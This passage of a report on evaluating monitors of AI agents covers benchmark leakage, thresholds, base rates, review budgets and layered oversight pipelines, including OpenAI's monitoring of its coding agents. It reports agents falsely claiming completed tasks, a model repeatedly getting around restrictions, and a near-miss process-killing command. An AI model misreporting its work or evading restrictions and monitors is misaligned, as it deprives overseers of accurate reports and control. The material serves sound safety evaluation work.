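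However, the new prompts are also written in a different style. One of the public prompts asks for a script that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the new prompts comes from someone who claims to work for a supplier and asks how to access the company's vendor database. The second request is harder to recognize as an attack, and without more context it may not be one. Even a guardrail that had seen none of the prompts would probably do worse on the new ones.

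New prompts in the old, blunt style would help distinguish between these explanations. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of them, its problem would be with disguised requests. If it caught far fewer, memorization of the public prompts would become a much more likely explanation.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalize, and singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for having the smallest gap between its scores on the two sets. But a guardrail that did equally badly on both sets would have no gap. The new set also favors indiscriminate flagging, since a program that flagged every prompt would be right 93% of the time. The two guardrails with the smallest gaps also let through the smallest shares of harmless prompts, so they may look strong partly because they flag more of everything.

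### A perfect score and a zero

Neves and colleagues report an even larger drop for a detector from the company Protect AI. Its F1 score was 100% on their 50 prompts but 0% on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 requests, half of them harmful. They consider this evidence of memorization.

The second set does not contain the kind of attack the detector was built to find. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* says the detector looks for prompt injection and "does not detect jailbreak attacks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The harmful prompts in JBB-Behaviors are plain requests for help with something harmful, such as writing malware, so a prompt injection detector that lets them pass is working as documented.

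The comparison with GuardNet was also uneven. Neves and colleagues describe each F1 on JBB-Behaviors as the best over all thresholds. But a detector with a low enough threshold flags everything, which gives an F1 of 66.7% on a set that is half harmful. The F1 of zero must therefore come from a fixed threshold, while GuardNet's F1 comes from its best threshold. Even so, GuardNet reached only 71.4%, slightly better than flagging everything, and it flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

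The perfect score may still be partly due to leakage. Protect AI trained its detector on many public datasets, including one of jailbreak prompts, and the 50 test prompts may repeat public attacks. Confirming this would require searching the training data for prompts that overlap with the test, or testing the detector on new prompt injections of similar difficulty.

Two other results are more informative about how this detector handles unfamiliar data. Protect AI reports an accuracy of 99.93% on its evaluation dataset and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets that it had not used for training. Recall hardly changed, but the published figures imply that the false alarm rate rose from about 0.1% to about 9%. The other result is in Meta's model card for a competing detector, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. Meta used AgentDojo, a test in which agents do face prompt injections, and compared detectors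 at settings that reduced the agents' useful work by 3%. Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2% of the attacks and Meta's prevented 78.4%. This is better evidence of a weakness than the zero, although it comes from a competitor. Frequent false alarms may partly explain the lower figure, because they also reduce useful work and so make it harder to stay within the 3% limit.

### Leaving out a whole benchmark

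Developers often train a detector on part of a benchmark and test it on the rest. If the benchmark has no duplicates, this keeps exact copies of test examples out of the training data, but both parts usually come from the same generator or group of annotators. A detector can learn patterns specific to that source and do well on the test part without being any better elsewhere. Leave-one-benchmark-out testing can reveal this problem. Developers train on several benchmarks, test on another, and repeat the process until each benchmark has been used for testing.

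Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, did this with six benchmarks of agent transcripts. Their detector, TACIT, runs a language model over a transcript and passes the model's internal activity to a small classifier trained on labeled examples. They first trained it on part of all six benchmarks and tested it on the remaining transcripts. They then trained it on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth. These are the F1 scores of their best version, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes:

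| Benchmark | Trained on all six | Tested benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0% | 89.4% |
| ASSEBench | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| ATBench | 94.5% | 58.7% |
| TraceSafe | 86.5% | 48.3% |
| Average | 86.2% | 65.7% |

On a balanced test, random guessing would get about 50%, so training on the other five benchmarks gave TACIT almost no help with TraceSafe. The second experiment used more test transcripts than the first, but this made little difference, because AgentDoG, a finished guardrail that Jiao and Anderson did not retrain, averaged 62.3% in the first experiment and 61.1% in the second. TACIT's lead over AgentDoG shrank from 23.9 points to 4.6. A company that buys a detector for its own agents is usually in the situation tested by the second experiment, because the detector's developers had no labeled transcripts from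 those agents.

Differences in style are only one possible reason for the fall. Each benchmark also has its own safety policy, and TACIT can't learn the left-out benchmark's policy without examples from it. That benchmark may also contain types of danger that the others lack. In some TraceSafe cases, the messages and final action are the same in the safe and unsafe versions, and only the tool's description differs. Jiao and Anderson found that language models represent this type of danger almost independently of openly harmful content, so examples of one help little with the other. Testers could separate these causes by giving the monitor the policy, or by leaving out one type of danger at a time.

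Leaving out a benchmark is less informative if another one with the same origin is kept in. AgentDoG's training data came from the same generation process as ATBench, so ATBench is not fully new to it. AgentDoG still scored only about 61% on ATBench, so a shared origin does not guarantee a good score.

The method requires retraining the detector once per benchmark, which usually only its developers can do. They can apply the same idea to a monitor that is just a general language model with instructions by writing the instructions and choosing the threshold on some benchmarks, then testing on another without changing anything.

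### What it takes to keep test cases unseen

If testers keep their cases private, developers can't write rules for them, but outsiders can't check the labels either. Toolmakers were able to dispute OWASP's cookie cases only because they could read them. Testers can give the cases to independent reviewers, who have to be paid and trusted. Repeated use also weakens a private test, because a developer who gets scores for 20 versions can publish the luckiest one, so testers need to limit the number of attempts. If the monitor runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor receives each test case the first time a tester runs it.

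To avoid that last problem, developers can hand over the detector instead. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents that sort a static analysis tool's real findings from its false alarms. Competitors submit their agent as a package with everything needed to run it. The testers load it into an isolated environment with the program under review, and the agent returns a verdict on each group of warnings. Vendors must therefore part with their software, and testers must pay for the computing. Because of the cost, Feiglin and Dar ran each combination of model and agent only once. The isolation is also incomplete when an agent is built on a commercial model, because the agent must send code to that model's provider.

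Submission alone does not keep the cases secret, and Feiglin and Dar published theirs. To guard against leakage, they used 299 real vulnerabilities that entered the public CVE register after February 2025, later than the training data of every model they tested. Software collects the cases, so the testers can replace them as new models appear. However, replacing the cases makes old and new scores hard to compare unless someone reruns the old detectors.

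Automatic collection also makes the labels less certain. The 2,438 negative cases are Semgrep warnings that Feiglin and Dar assume to be false after some filtering. Because the real vulnerabilities come from a different source, Feiglin and Dar trained simple classifiers on a numerical summary of each case to look for differences that give away the label. They measured the correlation between verdicts and labels, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best classifier reached 0.26 and the best AI agent 0.148. They call the classifiers' success limited, and the comparison is rough because they tested the classifiers on only a quarter of the data. But it suggests that a developer could top this ranking by training on the published cases, without getting any better at recognizing vulnerabilities.

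Fresh cases of unsafe agent behavior are scarcer than new vulnerabilities, so developers may not have enough to both build and test a monitor. One solution is to generate cases for development and save the real ones for the test. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did this for scanners, which are language models that search transcripts for flaws in a benchmark, such as broken tools or an agent having access to the answer. Like unsafe acts, these flaws are rare and hard to judge.

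The researchers found few clear flaws in their development transcripts, so they altered tasks to create more. They used these altered cases to improve the scanners' instructions, then froze the scanners and tested them on unaltered transcripts from other tasks, including three benchmarks that they had not used in development. None of the scores below include the altered cases. They are for the scanners that used GPT-5.4:

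| Flaw | F1 in development | F1 in the test | Recall in the test (95% confidence interval) | Confirmed cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 51% | 50% | 70% (58–84%) | 62 |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 30% | 25% (13–51%) | 20 |
| Answer easy to guess | 69% | 74% | 93% (80–100%) | 19 |
| Broken tools | 18% | 27% | 74% (42–100%) | 10 |

The scores did not fall on the unseen transcripts, which suggests that the scanners were not overfitted to the development data. However, the two sets of scores are not fully comparable. The human graders could read the scanners' output for the test transcripts but not for the development ones, which may have made them more likely to agree with the scanners on the test set. The scanners also had trouble in unfamiliar settings. They flagged almost every transcript from one cybersecurity benchmark for access to the answer,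 probably because its tasks require agents to look for hidden information.

Keeping generated cases out of the test made it harder to collect enough confirmed cases. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 of each flaw to estimate recall reasonably well. They reviewed 742 test transcripts, chosen to include many that the scanners had flagged, and still found fewer than 100 of each. With 10 confirmed cases of broken tools, the scanner's true recall could be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

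## Scores, thresholds and rare events

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score, for instance from 0 to 100. Whoever sets the threshold for flagging a case decides how to balance misses against false alarms, so a published recall figure depends on that threshold as well as on the detector.

### How a threshold trades misses for false alarms

To explain its scoring, OWASP uses a tool with 98% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose an agent monitor has these rates at a threshold of 50, and the following invented rates at other thresholds:

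| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 20% |
| 50 | 98% | 5% |
| 80 | 85% | 1% |
| 95 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 99 | 30% | 0.01% |

At a threshold of 99, the monitor raises 500 times fewer false alarms than at 50, but it finds less than a third as many unsafe transcripts.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends in the top right corner, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal between these corners, because a program that flags 30% of transcripts at random flags about 30% of both the unsafe and the safe ones. A good monitor's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

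Changing the threshold moves a monitor along its curve. The curve itself rises only if the monitor gets better at telling safe transcripts from unsafe ones. If a vendor announces that recall has risen from 85% to 98%, the monitor may have improved, or someone may have lowered the threshold from 80 to 50. Readers can't tell which without the false alarm rates.

In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge whether inputs contained prompt injections. They chose a threshold at which it missed none of the attacks in a calibration set. At that threshold, it also flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs.

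A language model that answers only yes or no also has a threshold, set implicitly by the wording of its instructions. Asking it to flag "anything suspicious" usually produces more hits and more false alarms than asking it to flag "clear violations". Testers who can't change the wording can measure only one point on the curve.

### Why most alarms are false when unsafe acts are rare

On a test with 100 unsafe and 100 safe transcripts, a monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false alarm rate produces 98 hits and 5 false alarms. Its precision is 98/103, or 95%.

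If only one transcript in 10,000 is unsafe, a million transcripts include 100 unsafe ones. The same monitor, with the same recall and false alarm rate, flags 98 of them, along with 5% of the 999,900 safe ones, which is 49,995 false alarms. Precision is 98/50,093, or 0.2%, so reviewers have to read about 511 flagged transcripts for each unsafe one they find.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. It states that the probability that a flagged transcript is unsafe equals

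P(unsafe | flag) = P(flag | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(flag)

Let *r* be recall, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate. A flag can come from an unsafe transcript, with probability *br*, or from a safe one, with probability (1 − *b*)*f*. Therefore

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the example, this is 0.000098 / (0.000098 + 0.049995), or 0.2%. For at least half the alarms to be real, the second term in the denominator must be no larger than the first. When unsafe transcripts are rare, this means the false alarm rate can be no higher than about *b* × *r*, which is just under 0.01% for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 98% recall.

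This table applies the formula to the invented monitor at three base rates:

| Threshold | Precision if 50% are unsafe | Precision if 2% are unsafe | Precision if 0.01% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 9% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 95% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 80 | 99% | 63% | 0.8% |
| 95 | 99.8% | 92% | 6% |
| 99 | 99.97% | 98% | 23% |

The three strictest settings have almost the same precision on a test in which half the transcripts are unsafe, but their precision differs by a factor of almost 30 when the detector is used where unsafe transcripts are rare.

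Security researchers have known for decades that when intrusions are very rare, a detector's precision depends much more on its false alarm rate than on its recall. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 records in a million are suspicious. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught all 20 would also flag about 10 harmless records, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, would be two-thirds. If its recall were only 70%, precision would still be 58%. But if the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

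Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will put up with, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. Some of the intrusion detectors he reviewed came close to the false alarm rate he required, at least in tests. Others exceeded it by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

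Rare events have the opposite effect on unflagged transcripts. In the example with a million transcripts, 99.9998% of the unflagged ones are safe. A vendor could advertise this number, but it is a poor measure of the monitor, because 99.99% of all the transcripts, flagged or not, are safe.

Tests of agent monitors rarely reflect these conditions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors meant to catch agents that an attacker has taken over or that behave abnormally. In test sets with both safe and unsafe cases, 16% to 86% of cases were unsafe, and none of the evaluations checked how the detectors would perform at other base rates.

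They also tested their own detectors, one of which had a recall of 77% and a false alarm rate of 19%. Half of the test set was attacks, so its precision was about 80%. Severe overselling occurred in about 2% of real coding sessions. If attacks were that common, the detector's precision would be 7.6%, or 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Precision also depends on which safe sessions are in the test. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% if all the safe sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", safe sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. A reported precision is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate and the kinds of safe session used. Testers who don't know the base rate can report precision for several plausible rates, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring, does with the same formula.

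### What each summary score hides

Testers often combine recall and the false alarm rate into a single number. This table gives four common formulas, where *P* is precision, and their values for the monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false alarm rate:

| Summary | Formula | If half are unsafe | If 1 in 10,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| F1 | 2*Pr* / (*P* + *r*) | 96.6% | 0.4% |
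| Youden index | *r* − *f* | 93% | 93% |
| g-mean² | *r*(1 − *f*) | 93.1% | 93.1% |

When unsafe cases are rare, a detector can miss all of them and still have high accuracy. If 1 case in 10,000 is unsafe, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, which is higher than the monitor's accuracy.

F1 has the opposite weakness because it ignores safe cases that the monitor correctly passes. It can be high on a test with few safe cases even if the monitor flags nearly all of them. In the main test by Lan and colleagues, 88% of the inputs were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 94%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% for detectors of failed agent runs, on a test set where 87% of the runs had failed. The paper calculates that, at a 10% false alarm rate and 63% recall,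 precision would be 25% if only 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

A detector can also get a high F1 because the safe cases in the test set are easy. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a prompt injection detector with an F1 above 98% on data like its training set. The detector flagged about a third of a harder set of harmless prompts on security-related topics, taken from public collections.

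The Youden index, which OWASP uses for its benchmark score, does not change with the base rate. On the ROC curve, it is the vertical distance between the detector's point and the diagonal for guessing, so guessing scores zero. The index is a poor guide when unsafe behavior is rare, because it gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false alarm rate. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is unsafe, then in a million transcripts one point of recall is a single unsafe transcript, while one point of the false alarm rate is 9,999 false alarms. Choosing the invented monitor's threshold by its Youden index would give 50, where only one alarm in 511 is real. The index falls to 84% at a threshold of 80 and 30% at 99.

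*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares two versions of an AI auditor. The version that checked every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe sessions and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. The version that checked only the actions chosen by a filter caught 72.8% and flagged 5.9%. The Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, is slightly higher for checking everything (69.7% against 66.9%). But if 1% of 10,000 sessions were unsafe, checking everything would find about 82 of them and raise about 1,160 false alarms, while the filtered version would find about 73 and raise about 580. Many companies would prefer the filtered version, which also used 69% fewer tokens. However, the difference in false alarm rates is based on only 68 safe sessions, of which the full version flagged eight and the filtered version flagged four.

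The g-mean² score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI of how easy it is to monitor different models. It is a sensible choice for comparing models because some misbehave more often than others, which would change F1 even if the monitor had the same recall and false alarm rate on each. G-mean² avoids this by multiplying recall by one minus the false alarm rate, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

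G-mean² is no better than the Youden index as a guide to alarm volume. If the false alarm rate in the example fell from 5% to 0.01% with no loss of recall, there would be 500 times fewer false alarms, but g-mean² would rise only from 93.1% to 98.0%. Guan and colleagues note that their monitors often raised almost no false alarms, so g-mean² was close to recall, but "almost no false alarms" could mean a rate of 1% or 0.01%. The scale of g-mean² is also less intuitive, since flipping a coin for each transcript scores 25%, compared with 0 on the Youden index.

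### The area under the curve and recall at a fixed false alarm rate

The area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Connecting the invented monitor's ROC points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.987.

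Most of that area is irrelevant in practice. False alarm rates above 20% take up 80% of the plot's width, but hardly anyone would run a monitor at those rates. Rates below 1% take up 1% of the width, so they can add no more than 0.01 to the AUC. If a second monitor had the same curve from 1% upward but caught nothing below that, its AUC would be about 0.980, only slightly lower than the first monitor's. Yet at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the first monitor would catch 60% of the unsafe transcripts and the second would catch none.

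Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the false alarm rate and reporting recall there. In the test by Lan and colleagues, the two measures ranked the best detectors differently:

| Detector | AUC | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 0.897 | 8.4% |
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 0.871 | 12.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.757 | 1.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0.714 | 0.9% |

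At this setting, the two versions of Prompt Guard did about as well as guessing, which would have a recall of 1%. The exact figures may not carry over to other data. Because 86% of the attacks came from one dataset and 97% of the harmless inputs from another, the detectors may have been responding partly to differences between the datasets. Still, the example shows that a detector with a respectable AUC can catch almost nothing at a 1% false alarm rate.

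*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) finds a similar pattern and suggests that the scores were poorly calibrated, so they did not work well as probabilities. Calibration can make a threshold easier to choose, but the usual methods rescale the scores without changing their order, so they can't improve the ROC curve. If harmless inputs had the highest scores before rescaling, they still will afterward.

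Recall at a fixed, realistic false alarm rate is the most useful single number for a monitor whose alarms people have to review. Like any overall recall, it can hide differences between types of unsafe behavior. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreak attacks in a language model's internal activity. Some had a high AUC for a family of attacks but caught few of those attacks at a low false alarm rate. The paper therefore recommends reporting recall separately for each family.

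### Scoring by review budget

Suppose a company's agents produce ten million transcripts a month, and its reviewers can handle 1,000 alerts a month. Even if every alert were false, the false alarm rate could be at most 1,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.01%. Reviewers also have to handle the true alerts, so the rate must be lower than that.

Research papers usually report recall at much higher false alarm rates. Tehabsim and colleagues use 5% to allow comparison with earlier work and 1% as a stricter setting for real use. On ten million transcripts, these rates would produce about 500,000 and 100,000 false alarms. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a guard model had a recall of 44.1% at a 2% false alarm rate, 38.8% at 1% and 33.7% at 0.5%. Even 0.5% is 50 times too high for the company in this example. Recall at 0.01% can't be higher than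 33.7%, but these figures don't show how much lower it would be.

The company also can't solve the problem by keeping a low threshold and reading a random sample of the alerts. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is unsafe, the month's transcripts include 1,000 unsafe ones. At a threshold of 50, the invented monitor would raise about 501,000 alerts, and a random sample of 1,000 alerts would contain about two unsafe transcripts. The 1,000 transcripts with the highest scores would contain about 230. This is why *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing a threshold based on how many alerts staff can handle.

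Testers can also score monitors under a fixed review budget. They let every monitor flag the same share of transcripts, known as the flag rate, and count how many of the unsafe ones it finds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this for false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but has not. For example, an airline's agent may tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database contains no such refund.

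Advani used recorded customer-service sessions in which software had checked whether the task was done. He trained a small detector on the wording of labeled transcripts and compared it with AI judges. When each flagged 10% of the sessions, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%. The judges tended to accept an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it had done the job.

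These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the detector and the judge were tested on different mixes. For the detector, the published rates imply that about 7% of the transcripts were false successes, which matches the full collection of 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. The judge's test had about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. The highest possible recall at a given flag rate is

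maximum recall = flag rate / base rate

(or 100% if that is lower). Even a perfect judge could therefore find at most about 21% of the false successes if it flagged 10% of its test.

The judge's published results at flag rates of 10% and 20% allow a rough correction for a set with 7% false successes. At a 10% flag rate, the judge would find about 15% of the false successes, while random flagging would find 10%. About one flag in ten would be right, compared with the published precision of 58%. The detector's lead is therefore real and very large, at least over this judge. Newer models may do better.

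The detector had also learned from labeled sessions of the same kind, which a company may not have. When Advani trained detectors on airline sessions and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, their AUC was between 0.66 and 0.70, compared with about 0.83 on unseen tasks from the same collection.

Results at several flag rates can help a company decide how much reviewing is worthwhile. Advani's figures for the detector translate into these approximate numbers for 1,000 transcripts, 70 of them false successes:

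| Transcripts reviewed | False successes found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 51% | 72% |
| 100 | 50 | 72% | 50% |
| 200 | 62 | 89% | 31% |

Reviewers find 36 cases in the first 50 reviews, 14 in the next 50, and only 12 in the 100 after that. Whether to do the last 100 depends on what a missed refund costs compared with a reviewer's time.

### Default settings and thresholds that drift

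Buyers often test products with their default settings. Lakera, which sells a guardrail for AI applications, advises against this. Its policies have sensitivity levels from L1 (lenient) to L4 (strict), and the default policy is the strictest. Lakera tells customers to test a recommended or custom policy instead, starting with a lenient level.

This advice is in Lakera's interest, but it is also correct. A detector with a strict default setting produces many false alarms, while a competitor with a lenient default will appear to miss more attacks. If two vendors sold the invented monitor under different names, one with a default threshold of 50 and the other with 95, a comparison at default settings would show recall of 98% and 60% for the same program.

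Using the same threshold for every product doesn't help, because scores have no common scale. Lan and colleagues also compared their detectors at 0.5, a common default. The GPT-5.5 judge caught 83% of the attacks and Jev caught 35%, but the judge's false alarm rate was 13% and Jev's was 5%. When both had a 1% false alarm rate, Jev caught more attacks. Shire and Kim found that even copies of one detector can score on different scales. They trained a detector five times with different random starting points, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

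For a fair comparison, testers should run every product on the same safe transcripts, adjust each one to the same false alarm rate, and then compare recall on the same unsafe transcripts. If one product gives only yes-or-no answers, they can adjust the others to match its false alarm rate. Results at default settings are still worth reporting for buyers who won't change them.

Lakera suggests aiming for a false positive rate of about 0.1% on the customer's own data, which would still mean 10,000 false alarms in ten million transcripts. It also advises customers to adjust the policy in response to test results, with help from its staff. That is a reasonable way to set up a product, but the final rates should be measured on transcripts that weren't used to adjust the policy.

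A threshold that gives the right false alarm rate in a test may not do so in real use. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds so that 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions raised an alarm. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector had a false alarm rate of 12% to 27%, depending on which language model it was reading. The curated set had only 200 prompts, so a 5% threshold depended on the ten highest scores, and a 1% threshold on the top two.

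New tools can have an even larger effect on agent monitors. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from their detectors to simulate tools the detectors had not seen in training. With its threshold unchanged, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and a more accurate detector's rose from 4.5% to 74%. Some of this increase is specific to detectors that rely on tool names. When the researchers trained a version of the second detector with some names hidden, its false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

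Companies should therefore set thresholds on recent safe transcripts from their own agents, and check them again when the agents get new tools.

### How many safe cases a low false alarm rate requires

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* safe transcripts. Its true false alarm rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because a small test can miss a rare error. If the transcripts are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

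(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*:

| Safe transcripts with no false alarm | Highest plausible false alarm rate | False alarms in ten million safe transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
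| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

To support a claimed false alarm rate of 0.01%, a vendor therefore needs about 30,000 safe transcripts with no false alarms. With one false alarm, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the vendor needs about 47,000 transcripts to support the same claim.

One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 825 safe transcripts and caught 76% of the attacks, so its measured precision was 100%. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate could be as high as 0.36%. If 1 in 10,000 sessions were an attack, precision could then be as low as 2%.

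The rule also applies to misses. A monitor that catches all 30 unsafe transcripts in a test could still miss about 10% of such cases in the long run.

A test with 30,000 safe transcripts is less work than it sounds, because testers can use ordinary sessions and read only the ones the monitor flags. But the sessions need to be independent. If they come from a few users or are variations on one task, 30,000 sessions provide much weaker evidence than the rule implies.

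## From the agent's action to a human decision

A company monitors its agents so that someone learns of an unsafe action and can respond. The monitor's recall measures only how often it flags unsafe actions in the sessions it receives. The session also has to reach the monitor, any later filters have to keep the flag, and a reviewer has to recognize the problem, all early enough for the response to matter.

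### A chain of stages

Suppose that a company's agents produce 1,000 unsafe sessions in a year. With these invented success rates, 683 of them end in a correct human judgment:

| Stage | Success rate | Unsafe sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor receives the session | 99.9% | 999 |
| The monitor flags it | 95% | 949 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 80% | 759 |
| A reviewer judges it correctly | 90% | 683 |

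The company therefore catches about 68% of the unsafe sessions, even though its monitor has a recall of 95%. If reviewers get to three-quarters of the caught sessions in time to limit the damage, they can limit it in 51% of all unsafe sessions.

A filter might be a second, more expensive model that rereads each flagged session and discards those it classifies as harmless. Companies need filters because reviewers can't read every flagged session, and most flags are false when unsafe sessions are rare. But filters also discard true alarms, and in the example they lose 190 unsafe sessions, while the monitor misses 50. Raising the monitor's recall from 95% to 99% would increase the overall rate from 68% to 71%, while raising the share of true alarms that the filters keep from 80% to 95% would increase it to 81%.

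Filters also make it easy to publish a misleading pair of numbers. A company could measure recall on the monitor's original flags and the false alarm rate on the flags that remain after filtering. Both figures would be correct, but reviewers would see fewer true alarms than readers would expect from the recall figure.

Multiplying the rates works only if testers measure each one on the sessions that passed the previous stage. Suppose half of the unsafe sessions are data leaks and half are deletions. The monitor flags only leaks, and the filter keeps only deletions. Tested separately on all the unsafe sessions, each has a success rate of 50%. Multiplying those rates gives 25%, but no unsafe session gets through both stages. If both recognized only leaks, 50% would get through.

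The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to follow the same cases from start to finish. Testers can plant synthetic attacks among ordinary sessions, without telling the reviewers which sessions are planted, and count how many the reviewers report. If reviewers report 137 of 200 planted attacks, the overall rate is about 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 75%. The counts at each stage also show at which stage the other 63 were missed. Testers should plant only a few attacks at a time, because reviewers who suddenly see many real-looking attacks will probably read more carefully.

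Planted sessions don't test coverage, since the testers put them where the monitor will read them. To measure coverage, a company needs to compare the list of monitored sessions with a separate record of what its agents did, such as usage logs kept for billing.

### What OpenAI has published about its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read the whole session, including the agent's reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of sessions. OpenAI said the more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

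These figures imply at most one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, but they don't show how often the agents misbehaved. If 800 of the 1,000 alerts were correct, there would have been 1,000 real cases at 80% recall, or 8,000 at 10% recall. OpenAI wrote that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic, so readers can't tell from its figures which number is closer to the truth.

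OpenAI has since changed its monitors and the way it tests them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. The company paused internal access after the model repeatedly got around restrictions. It then added a monitor that follows the whole session as it unfolds and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it.

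To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and had it work through them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. OpenAI published no counts. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. This miss is minor if severity means the damage done, but more serious if it means the damage the agent risked. Testers should choose between these definitions before they see which cases the monitor missed.

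Another complication, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the model does not always repeat its earlier misbehavior in a rerun. If a rerun produces no alert, the detector may have missed the misbehavior or there may have been none, so someone has to check what the agent did. The test is also limited to incidents that somebody noticed the first time.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes four automated layers that come before a human response. Activation probes look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, then a model reviews sessions, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. OpenAI now evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitoring. Audits of real traffic could fill the gap that the company described in March if they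 include enough of the sessions that no layer flagged.

Each added layer can also miss unsafe sessions. If four layers run in sequence and each passes on 95% of the unsafe sessions it receives, about 81% of those sessions reach a person. If any layer could send a session to reviewers on its own, fewer would be missed, but reviewers would get more false alarms. The recall of one layer is hard to interpret without knowing how the company arranges its layers.

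Companies now also use their monitors to compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use among its methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. In September, OpenAI had reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means half as much misbehavior only if the monitor's recall and false alarm rate were about the same for both models. For example, if a model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor has a recall of 80% and no false alarms, the model gets 80 flags. If a newer model misbehaved just as often but in ways that were harder to spot, and recall fell to 40%, it would get 40 flags.

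*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test for METR that found gaps in monitoring coverage. A recall figure cannot show such gaps. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

### GovAI's critique and recommendations

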